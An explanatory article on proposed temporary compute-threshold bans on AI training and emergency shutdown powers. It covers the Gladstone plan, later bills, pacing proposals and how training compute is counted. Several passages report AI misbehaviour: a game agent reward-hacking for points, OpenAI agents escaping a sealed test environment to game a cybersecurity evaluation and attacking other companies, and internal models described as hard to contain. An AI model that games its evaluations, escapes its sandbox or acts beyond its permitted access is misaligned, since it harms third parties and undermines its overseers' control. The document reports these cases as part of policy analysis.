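# Temporary compute-threshold bans on advanced AI, and emergency executive powers over AI incidents

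## The two proposals and the report that joined them

A temporary compute-threshold ban is a law that makes it temporarily illegal to train artificial intelligence (AI) models with more than a set amount of computing power. It applies to every developer, before anyone has built such a model. Emergency powers over AI incidents are powers that a legislature grants the executive in advance, to act quickly and outside ordinary procedure when an AI system causes serious harm or comes close to it. The strongest of these is the power to issue a shutdown order, a binding instruction to slow, suspend or switch off a system. Emergency powers are used only after something has gone wrong, and usually against a particular company or system.

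The two proposals reached a wide public together in March 2024, in a plan that Gladstone AI, a four-person American company, had written for the US State Department. In *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) asked Congress to create an agency to license advanced AI and to provide emergency powers for responding to fast-moving incidents. In the full text, they also called for a ban on the largest training runs.

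### Where the report came from

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who ran Gladstone, had been briefing American officials on AI risk since 2021. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, many of those officials agreed that the risks were significant but said that dealing with them was another department's job. Late in 2021, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose work includes chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, took an interest. In October 2022 the bureau invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the work, which was part of a federal contract worth $250,000.

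The brothers and their co-author Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official, spent thirteen months on the plan. They consulted more than 200 people, including American, British and Canadian officials, cloud companies, security experts and staff at the leading AI laboratories. They delivered the 247-page report on 26 February 2024 and published it on 11 March. The first page carries a disclaimer that the contents do not reflect the views of the State Department or the US government. The government paid for the plan but did not endorse it, so calling it a "government report" is misleading. Edouard Harris recalled in 2025 that the team had met heavy resistance behind the scenes to printing the word "extinction", and even "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system that outperforms people across all economically and strategically important work).

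The design reflects the bureau's work on arms control. Arms-control specialists worry about "breakout", the time a country would need to build a bomb once it decided to. Harris and colleagues applied the idea to AI, defining a breakout timeline as the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a model equal to the best then in existence. Much of the rest also resembles nuclear policy, including export controls on a scarce input (here, advanced chips), licences for those who handle the dangerous material, and eventually an international agency to verify that states comply.

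### Weaponization and loss of control

The plan is organised around two dangers. One is weaponization, the deliberate use of AI to do harm. *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2023), a companion study that the State Department also funded, lists mass cyberattacks, disinformation, autonomous robots and biological weapons among the likeliest forms. It stresses that although GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, cost more than $100 million to train, someone who gets hold of a finished model can adapt it as a weapon for hundreds of dollars. A government therefore has the best chance of stepping in during training, the expensive stage.

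Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intent and they cannot promptly stop it. The survey's explanation begins with a small experiment in which OpenAI researchers trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it for points. The program learned to circle the wrong way inside an enclosed area, smashing into walls and collecting points, and it scored very highly without racing. Harris and colleagues argued that this fault is general, because developers cannot specify exactly what they want and so train systems on a measurable substitute. The harder they train, the further the behaviour drifts from what they intended. In a system able to plan and to act in the world, the same drift could cause damage on a national scale.

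A boat going in circles is weak evidence for that last step, and the authors conceded that nobody knew at what level of ability AI would become difficult to control. They therefore wanted the government to leave a wide margin of safety by setting its limit well below that level, even though it could not measure where the level was. Much of the dispute over the ban is about whether that is reasonable.

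### The ban and its two lines

To draw such a line, lawmakers need something to count. Developers train a model by running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters or "weights", until the outputs improve. Each arithmetic step in this process is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total used to train a model is its training compute. An H100, the Nvidia chip that large developers were buying in 2024, can perform about 10^15 FLOP a second in theory and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. On that assumption, 10,000 of them would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days.

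Training compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before a run begins, while a model's abilities are harder to determine in advance. The survey by Harris and colleagues found that models trained with more compute and data were consistently more capable, but that dangerous abilities come to light only through trial and error, once the model exists. The survey also contains the main objection to relying on compute, which is that no single factor clearly separates safe models from those that people can readily turn into weapons. A compute threshold is a proxy, and it becomes less reliable as algorithmic progress (improvement in methods) lets models reach the same ability with less compute.

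As TIME described the scheme, Congress would outlaw training above an upper compute threshold set by the new agency. Frontier companies would need a government licence before training or deploying a model above a lower threshold. RAND defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models at the time of its development, so what counts as frontier changes as models improve. A threshold set in FLOP does not adjust automatically, and the plan gave the agency the job of changing it. The agency could raise the upper threshold as evidence accumulated that leading models were safe, or lower it if existing models turned out to have dangerous abilities.

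The ban was temporary in the sense that an official finding could ease it. The scheme, as TIME reported it, had no expiry date. A company that met every licence condition still could not cross the upper threshold until the agency raised it. The authors expected the prohibition to "moderate race dynamics between all AI developers", because a company that holds back under a shared threshold does not give a rival the lead. They also hoped it would ease the pressure on the chip industry to build ever faster hardware. Both effects depend on the threshold binding every major developer, including those abroad.

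The full report gave illustrative thresholds of 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, which sorted models into four tiers. Obligations increased with each tier, and training models in the top tier was banned. A second-tier model that scored 70 per cent or more on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, moved up to the third tier whatever its compute. OpenAI never published GPT-4's training compute, but outside estimates of about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would put it in the banned tier, although it had already been on sale for a year when the report came out.

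TIME described a milder version, in which the agency might set the upper threshold just above models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. The two versions differ by a factor of about two, which is within the error of the estimates, but that difference would have decided whether OpenAI's main product was legal. A statute that bans "training above 10^25 FLOP" needs to specify how developers count FLOP and what happens to models already in use.

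Edouard Harris later corrected readers who had taken the tiers as the proposal. Harris wrote that all the numbers were "solely examples and not actual recommendations", meant to show how a regulator could calculate thresholds consistent with one another. The plan left the choice of figures to the agency because any concrete figure, on this view, would soon be out of date. The calculation begins with a lead time, which in the example is the minimum of 18 months that any actor should need to train an equivalent of GPT-4, even on worst-case assumptions. By rough arithmetic, spreading 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP over 18 months takes about 1,100 H100 chips in constant use. A regulator who wanted that much warning would therefore have to keep unlicensed developers below roughly that number of chips, and lower still if their methods were improving.

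The correction is fair, since the executive summary invites regulators to set their own thresholds. The problem remains, though, because numbers in a government-commissioned plan tend to become the starting point for negotiation, and these were low even by the standards of the day. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. The example ban began at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of that reporting threshold.

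Greg Allen, who directed an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made a related point to TIME. American policy had used compute thresholds to trigger transparency and other regulatory duties, Allen said, but never to mark where training became a crime. Allen thought the ban "extremely unlikely to be adopted by the United States government" unless some outside shock changed minds. This forecast doesn't address whether a ban would work, but it suggests that one might pass in the weeks after a disaster, when legislators have little time to draft. Even someone who shares Allen's doubts therefore has a practical reason to work out the details beforehand.

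### The emergency powers

The emergency powers take up far less of the plan. In the executive summary, they are one item in a proposed system of civil and criminal liability. Harris and colleagues ask Congress to define powers for "dangerous and fast-moving AI-related incidents which could cause irreversible national security harms", which serves as a rough trigger for using them. Elsewhere in the summary, they explain the need for such powers by warning that events could overtake ordinary policymaking before its results took effect.

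The full report lists the steps officials could take, in order of severity. They could suspend a developer's licence, order a company to halt particular capabilities and take precautions, or, at the extreme, impose a general moratorium. To allow fast action, companies would have to comply at once, but they could sue afterwards for economic damages if the government's action proved unjustified. That gives officials some reason for care, because taxpayers would pay for a mistake. It does less for a hospital or bank that was relying on the service when it was shut off.

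The mildest step on the list, suspending a licence, works only where developers hold licences, so a country that adopted the emergency powers without the rest of the plan would need a different first step. Every step also assumes that the company can comply. If a developer has released an open-weight model, one whose weights are published, anyone can run a copy, and an order to the developer does not affect those copies. Edouard Harris told TIME that once a dangerous model is out, "all you can do is just take the damage". The plan therefore urged the authorities to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail for offenders. Allen sympathised with the worry but asked whether open-source developers would move to Europe.

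The executive summary does not mention drone swarms, groups of robots that coordinate with little or no human steering, although the emergency powers are sometimes mentioned alongside them. In the passage that TIME quoted, "swarm robotics" is an example of weaponization, next to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The 2023 survey likewise treats drone swarms as a threat "against which no robust defenses yet exist". A swarm attack might well meet the three-part trigger, but so might runaway software, and the summary does not limit the powers to either.

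### An earlier treaty draft

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil put a compute limit and emergency measures in one document before Gladstone did. The main provision of their 2023 draft international treaty was a global cap on compute, and like Gladstone's proposal it set two thresholds. Above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, states would have to regulate AI systems and make developers show that they had safeguards in place. Above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, states would have to prohibit the systems, for armies as well as companies. The prohibition covered possession and use, so if outside estimates of GPT-4's compute were right, OpenAI would have had to withdraw the model. The parties would review the upper threshold every year, because they expected dangerous systems to need less compute as methods improved. An international agency could lift it on compelling evidence that people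 could build human-level AI safely.

The emergency article would require each state to develop a response plan, test it regularly, and demonstrate that it could halt a training run before or just after the run crossed the line, or cut off outside access to a dangerous model. The Gladstone summary leaves this to separate contingency planning. Gladstone's list gives officials legal authority to issue an order, while the treaty draft addresses whether the order would work. A government could easily have the legal authority without the practical ability, or the reverse.

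Parts of the draft are loosely worded. It requires states to report "large concentrations of advanced hardware" but never defines "large". It also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, although developers do most of their training in shorter, faster number formats. A lawyer could argue that, read literally, this definition excludes much of a modern training run. The table compares the draft's thresholds with others from the period. The times in it assume 10,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their rated speed.

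| Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 10,000 H100s | What the figure marked |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 4 minutes | Treaty draft: regulation begins |
| 10^23 | 7 hours | Gladstone example: second tier begins |
| 10^24 | 3 days | Treaty draft: ban begins. Gladstone example: third tier begins |
| 10^25 | 29 days | Gladstone example: ban begins |
| 2.1 × 10^25 | 2 months | Outside estimate for GPT-4 |
| 10^26 | 9½ months | US executive order of 2023: duty to report |

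Others took up the combination after Gladstone, usually in a softer form. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill that combined permits and hardware monitoring with emergency powers (reviewed by thezvi in *RTFB*). The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked the Trump administration for a "targeted moratorium" on uncontrollable systems and for an alert and emergency response capacity inside government. In Britain the House of Lords debated a moratorium on 29 January 2026, and one speaker urged ministers to consider an international agreement as well (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

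By 2026, legislatures had taken up both compute thresholds and shutdown orders. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, imposed transparency requirements on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations but did not ban those models. The AI Kill Switch Act dealt with government orders to shut down AI systems.

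## Deciding whether a temporary ban is justified

A temporary ban would turn lawful work into a crime, and it would bind developers who have harmed nobody. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Coming models could do irreversible harm.
2. Competition keeps developers from stopping on their own.
3. Lighter rules, such as reporting, audits and licensing, would bind too late or too weakly.
4. Delay lowers the risk.

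The argument needs all four premises. If developers would stop when they saw danger, or if a licensing agency could stop them in time, a legislature would have no reason to ban anything. If delay achieved nothing, a ban would have drawbacks and no benefits. People also use "pause" and "ban" for several different measures, and a good argument for one may be a poor argument for another.

### Measures that resemble a temporary ban

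Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It would also temporarily ban work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, starting immediately and ending when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", according to *Sanders, Casar to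 Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Sanders's office.

The two bans need separate defences because they rest on different assumptions and cover different systems. A permanent ban assumes that nobody will ever be able to build such a system safely, or that nobody should, while a temporary ban assumes only that nobody can do so yet. The temporary ban has the same compute threshold as the example ban in the Gladstone plan. That threshold is below outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute, so the ban would cover practically every frontier model of 2026.

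The reach of the permanent ban depends on how the bill defines superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. On 3 September, the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Under that early wording, a prosecutor could have argued that the permanent ban covered Astra, which was already on sale.

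Sanders had earlier introduced a bill to stop construction instead. *S. 4214*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would halt the building of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. That would limit the growth of computing capacity, but companies could go on training in the data centres they already have. Leahy and Alfour make this objection in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. They add that companies could build abroad or invest in better algorithms. Their example is GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that may have cost about $43,000 to train. Training an equivalent model now costs about $73, a nearly 600-fold reduction that required no new data centre.

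Unlike a ban, licensing lets a developer go ahead once it has satisfied the regulator. The Gladstone plan applied bans and licensing at different thresholds, while the Sanders bill starts with a pause and follows it with charters.

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement with 1,171 signatures on its own page and more than 1,200 by other counts. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that development might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing, which means slowing development without stopping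 it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the tools are for slowing AI if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories did not commit to a ban, or even to a slowdown now, so citing the statement as support for a ban overstates it.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further and proposed limits for the whole industry, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. The limits would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete safety milestone, such as a new way to monitor what models are doing. The proposal has the form of a temporary ban, but it is voluntary and does not measure compute. Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common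 limits" for training, but* that OpenAI and Anthropic models divide text into units of different sizes, so a naive comparison of perplexity would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are.

| Measure | What it stops | When it ends | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban | Training above a compute threshold | On a date, or when conditions are met | The pause in the Sanders bill |
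| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Building or deploying systems that surpass people | Never | The main prohibition in the Sanders bill |
| Data-centre halt | Construction of new data centres | When Congress passes safeguards | S. 4214 |
| Licensing | Training or release without permission | For each developer, when it qualifies | Charters after the Sanders pause |
| Pacing | Nothing outright; it slows the frontier | When officials or developers relax it | *Pacing the Frontier* |

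Some older demands fall between these rows. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) reproduces two of them. A 2023 open letter called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In a later statement, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with others, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. They asked for less than Sanders did, because their prohibition could end.

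### The prospect of irreversible harm

The best public evidence for this premise comes from accidents at the laboratories. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks unaided) had broken out of a sealed test environment, reached the internet and attacked the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. The CoastRunners boat had the same fault when it circled for points, but it could act only within its game. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office said that more than 1,000 agents had exchanged tens of thousands of messages and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Sanders was promoting a bill and so had an interest in publicizing the incident, but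 Anthropic and Meta have also acknowledged cases in which their systems hacked other companies.

Nobody died in these incidents, and the damage was the kind companies can repair. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objected on this ground that "many of the most dire risks remain speculative" while the benefits are already tangible (ITIF 2026). Supporters of a ban have no example of the catastrophe they most fear, so they have to extrapolate from a break-in at two software companies.

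They do have the opinions of people who work with the newest models. In November, more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). The sources said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

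This testimony comes from anonymous people and concerns tests that no outsider can inspect. The account gives no figure for "many employees", and those who talk to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues. But the companies' replies did not contradict the account. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Some employees have also spoken under their own names. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the Sanders bill. Scholz called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course. All this is good evidence that informed people are alarmed, but weaker evidence of how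 likely the harm is, because they disagree and none of them can measure it.

When critics call the case for a ban speculative, supporters usually reply that a government cannot wait for an example of irreversible harm before acting to prevent it. That is true, but the same argument would justify banning almost anything that somebody feared. It is stronger here because the incidents show that systems have got out of their developers' control and that the developers did not notice at once. It is still uncertain how much worse the next failure would be.

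The evidence also bears on what a law should restrict. Mills's sources doubted that companies could safely release their models, but a ban on release alone would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, the incident that did most to change minds, because unreleased models were behind it. As Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A ban on training would still let companies run the models they had already finished. A legislator who believed Mills's sources would therefore also need to limit how companies use their existing models.

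### Competition between developers

*Pacing the Frontier* says that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two laboratories can each pause or continue. If both pause, both are safer and neither loses ground, but if only one pauses, the other takes its customers and investors. Each therefore does better by continuing, whatever its rival does, so both continue even though both would prefer a joint pause. A law that binds both removes the incentive to continue while the other pauses. The stakes extend beyond the laboratories, because roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market is now tied to expectations about AI.

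Developers have nevertheless stopped on their own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its training. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. These cases count against the claim by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office that the companies have taken no meaningful steps to honour earlier promises to stop when their safeguards fell short. They show that a developer will stop to fix a fault it has found, but neither tests whether one would stay stopped for a year while a rival trained a better model.

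Pachocki's common limits could resolve the dilemma without a statute. If every leading developer accepted the same limit, none would fall behind by respecting it. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that laboratories should start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes Casar's objection that leaving companies to make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". Voluntary limits are weak in practice because a company can abandon one just when it would gain most from doing so. Still, if developers adopted one and let outsiders check it, the case for a statutory ban would be considerably weaker.

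Another objection is that the largest firms, which are asking for government help, might shape a ban to suit themselves. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI helped shape the wording of the employees' statement. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. In a dispute over state AI laws, Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that the largest technology firms want to shape a legal environment that is more permissive as well as clearer. With a ban, they could lobby for a threshold just above the model they plan to train next, or for an exemption for models they have already trained. That exemption would let OpenAI and Anthropic keep their unreleased systems while the law stopped anyone else from matching them.

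However, a ban hurts the leading AI companies most, because few others can afford training runs near a high threshold, and smaller firms can keep improving their models until they reach it. Lobbyists also have less opportunity to influence a fixed threshold after enactment than an agency that decides each application on its merits. The risk of industry influence is greatest while legislators are writing the bill. They can reduce it by choosing the threshold without reference to any company's plans and by limiting the use of existing models.

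### Reporting, audits and licences

Several rules lighter than a ban were already in force or under discussion in 2026. California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office sets out a federal scheme based on companies' own safety frameworks and independent verification organisations. A proposal from Sen. Blackburn's office would create a programme in the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced systems and collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control.

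Reporting rules let officials learn that a training run is happening but not stop it. Auditors can find faults, but they depend heavily on what the developer knows and shows them. If OpenAI did take nearly two weeks to notice that its agents had broken out, an auditor relying on the company's reports would have found out even later. An auditor with direct access to internal systems might find out sooner.

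Licensing is a stronger alternative because, like a ban, it applies before training begins, but it can let safe projects through. The main argument for a ban over licensing is that licensing would take longer to set up. A licensing agency needs staff, tests and standards, and the United States has no such agency for AI. A ban would block training above the compute threshold while the government built one.

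Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, worked this reasoning into a sequence of measures. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing broadly enough to include a full stop, and they think the government could require one with little setup time. They propose four options, in rising order of difficulty:

- **A temporary pause on improving frontier models.** Officials could enforce it by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers.
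- **Minimum shares of computing power.** A company might have to devote 70 per cent to outside customers and 25 per cent to safety work whose code and results it publishes. That would leave 5 per cent for everything else, including private work on more capable models.
- **A limit on using AI to do AI research.** Companies could use only models that had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.
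- **A cap on risk.** Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company and enforce a maximum, for example less than 1 per cent existential risk a month.

The second and third are alternatives to each other. Lifland and colleagues think the last would be the best if officials carried it out well, because companies could earn the right to advance by becoming safer. But the example figure of a 1 per cent risk a month is less strict than it sounds, because it adds up to about 11 per cent over a year. The assessors would also have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened.

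These researchers see the pause as a stopgap. They suggest skipping it if catastrophic abilities still seem far enough away, and going straight to the shares of computing power or the limit on AI research. So even among people who want to slow AI for safety, the case for a ban depends on how soon they expect danger and how long the alternatives would take to set up.

Opponents of regulation doubt that a government would do any of this well. Thierer argued in testimony to a congressional committee that Europe "decimated its digital technology sector with over-regulation" and that the United States should not follow. His argument is about technology regulation in general, and it applies more strongly to licensing than to a ban. Under a ban, officials check whether a training run exceeds a compute threshold, while licensing requires them to judge whether a system is safe. Lifland and colleagues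 concede that a risk cap is more exposed to "government malice and/or incompetence" than their simpler options. Someone with a low opinion of regulators therefore has some reason to prefer a ban to licensing, if the government is to act at all.

Ending the ban also requires a competent agency. Under the Sanders bill, the pause would stay in force if the department was slow to hire or could not agree on its rules, even if no one had decided to extend it. An incompetent department might therefore never lift the ban, which is a different risk from an incompetent licensing agency that might approve a dangerous model.

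### What delay buys and what it costs

Delay is most clearly useful when it gives someone time to finish a known task. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had found flaws in widely used software that people had missed for nearly two decades. If attackers do not get a comparable model for another year, the software's maintainers have that year to fix the flaws. Altman similarly said in the summer that developers might have to slow down to let society "harden" around new capabilities.

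A temporary ban is less certain to help with controlling AI itself. According to Mills, researchers have not found technical solutions for controlling the most advanced models, and insiders disagree about whether any exist. If solutions do exist, extra time should help, provided somebody uses it for research. A ban on training alone does not require that research, but the rule reserving a quarter of computing power for published safety work does. If there is no solution, a ban would only postpone the harm unless it became permanent. A ban could also be less effective because researchers would keep improving their methods, other countries might continue training, and unused hardware could allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the ban ended.

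A ban can delay beneficial uses of AI, and a result from November 2026 gives an example. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a task researchers usually do with specialised biology models. In laboratory tests on a set of five targets, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding. About 11 per cent of the designs bound, according to UA.News (2026) in a summary of a *Nature* news report. Many drugs work by binding to a chosen protein, so this is a step towards medicine. If Congress had banned training above 10^25 FLOP in 2024, OpenAI could hardly have trained these models legally.

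The example does not show how large the loss would be. Binding is an early stage in making a drug, and years of trials follow. Specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, and a ban on large general-purpose models might not cover them. A ban passed now would not erase the existing designs, but it would delay whatever the next generation of models could add. It would also interrupt the use of the model in this example unless legislators exempted finished models.

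A ban would hold back mathematics as well as medicine. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. The most powerful internal models are producing some of the best scientific results, but they also most alarm their developers, so it is difficult to design a ban that stops only the dangerous work.

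Suppose that a one-year ban delays medical advances that would have saved a million lives. If the ban is meant to prevent human extinction, which would kill about 8 billion people, it saves more lives on average than the delay loses as long as it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. If it is meant to prevent an engineered epidemic that would kill 20 million people, it has to lower the chance of the epidemic by more than 5 percentage points. These figures are illustrative, but they show why people who take extinction seriously will accept a ban on slight evidence, while people who expect at worst a large disaster want to know much more about what it would achieve.

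The argument for a ban fails if the ban doesn't lower the risk. If a ban shifted development towards less careful developers, it would raise the risk, and the greater the possible harm, the stronger the case against the ban would be. For someone worried about extinction, the setback to medicine matters much less than whether a ban would make a catastrophe less likely.

### Who supports which measure

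PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, comes closest to accepting the whole argument. It wants a pause on training general systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control, and it would make the pause permanent if nobody ever learns to make them safe. The pause would cover a system if it had more than 10^12 parameters, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, or if its developers expected it to exceed GPT-4's abilities. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would be exempt. The group thinks individual countries should start at once, but it expects a long pause to need a treaty and an international agency because no country will give up its competitive advantage alone.

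The proposal dates from October 2024. In late 2026, a limit set at the level of GPT-4 would forbid training any model comparable to the ones companies now sell.

Leahy and Alfour accept the danger and the problem of competition, but they reach a different conclusion about what a country should ban on its own. ControlAI wants a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence, with mutual inspection and penalties for states that break it. The group also supports national bans on superintelligence without waiting for other countries, arguing that an uncontrollable system threatens the government that hosts it. It opposes unilateral restrictions on what it calls precursors, including computing power and the AI systems now in use, because these bring military, scientific and economic strength. It would restrict them through agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined. On that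 reasoning, ControlAI should also oppose a national compute threshold set as low as 10^25 FLOP, even though it shares most of PauseAI's fears. In Britain, lawmakers have proposed a national ban on superintelligence, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. One supporter defended the proposal by calling such a system "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

The laboratories publicly accept that their models may become dangerous and that competition makes it hard to stop. Anthropic called in June 2026 for a globally coordinated way to pause, and OpenAI's leaders have argued for pacing. They have endorsed the ability to slow down together, under conditions still to be settled. Some of their employees want the companies to go further, and several told Mills that executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks are.

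President Trump has opposed a halt mainly because the White House sees AI as a race with China. Roll Call reported that in September he told the United Nations he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins the race "wins". His tone had softened by early November, when *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (Reuters, 2026) quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind. Such guardrails might include audits or testing, but a ban that bound only American companies would plainly fail his condition.

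Outside government, critics of a halt disagree about what to do instead. ITIF wants safety research and testing to proceed alongside the development of more capable systems, and it argues that a ban would give up medical and economic gains while China continued its own development. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, takes the danger more seriously. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised Sanders and Casar for confronting superintelligence but asked for "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between the United States and China.

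## Choosing the compute threshold and keeping it current

A legislature that wants a ban has to choose a threshold. For most language models, a short formula shows on which side of it a planned run would fall:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Models process text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. For each training token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A ban above 10^24 FLOP would make that training run a crime, but a ban above 10^25 FLOP would not.

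Inspectors can check the figure against the hardware. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 10,000 H100 chips would finish this run in about 18 days. But an inspector who knew only the number of chips and days would have to guess the speed. A guess of 60 per cent would put the same run at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, almost at the higher threshold. A law that relies on inspection should therefore also require developers to keep logs of what the chips did.

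The formula is easy to misapply to models that use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, while counting all of them gives 6 × 10^25. The lower figure is correct because the chips do no arithmetic with the unused parameters. A statute should therefore set the threshold in operations performed and leave the formula to official guidance.

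### What the law has to count

The formula covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers also do much other work, and a law has to specify which of it counts toward the threshold.

Suppose a larger model, with 400 billion parameters, generated 2 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in the example. After pretraining, the developer uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces what succeeds. The model generates 4 trillion tokens in these attempts and is trained on all of them. Generating each token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, for a total of eight. The developer had also abandoned an earlier pretraining run halfway through.

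| Work | Calculation | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Data written by the larger model | 2 × 400 billion × 2 trillion | 1.6 × 10^24 | 7.9 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8 × 70 billion × 4 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 1.01 × 10^25 |
| Abandoned run | Half of pretraining | 3.2 × 10^24 | 1.33 × 10^25 |

Existing laws would give different totals for this model. California's SB 53 counts the original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, which comes to 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act also lists synthetic data generation, which brings the total to 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP. The model would therefore exceed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP under the EU's counting rules but not under California's.

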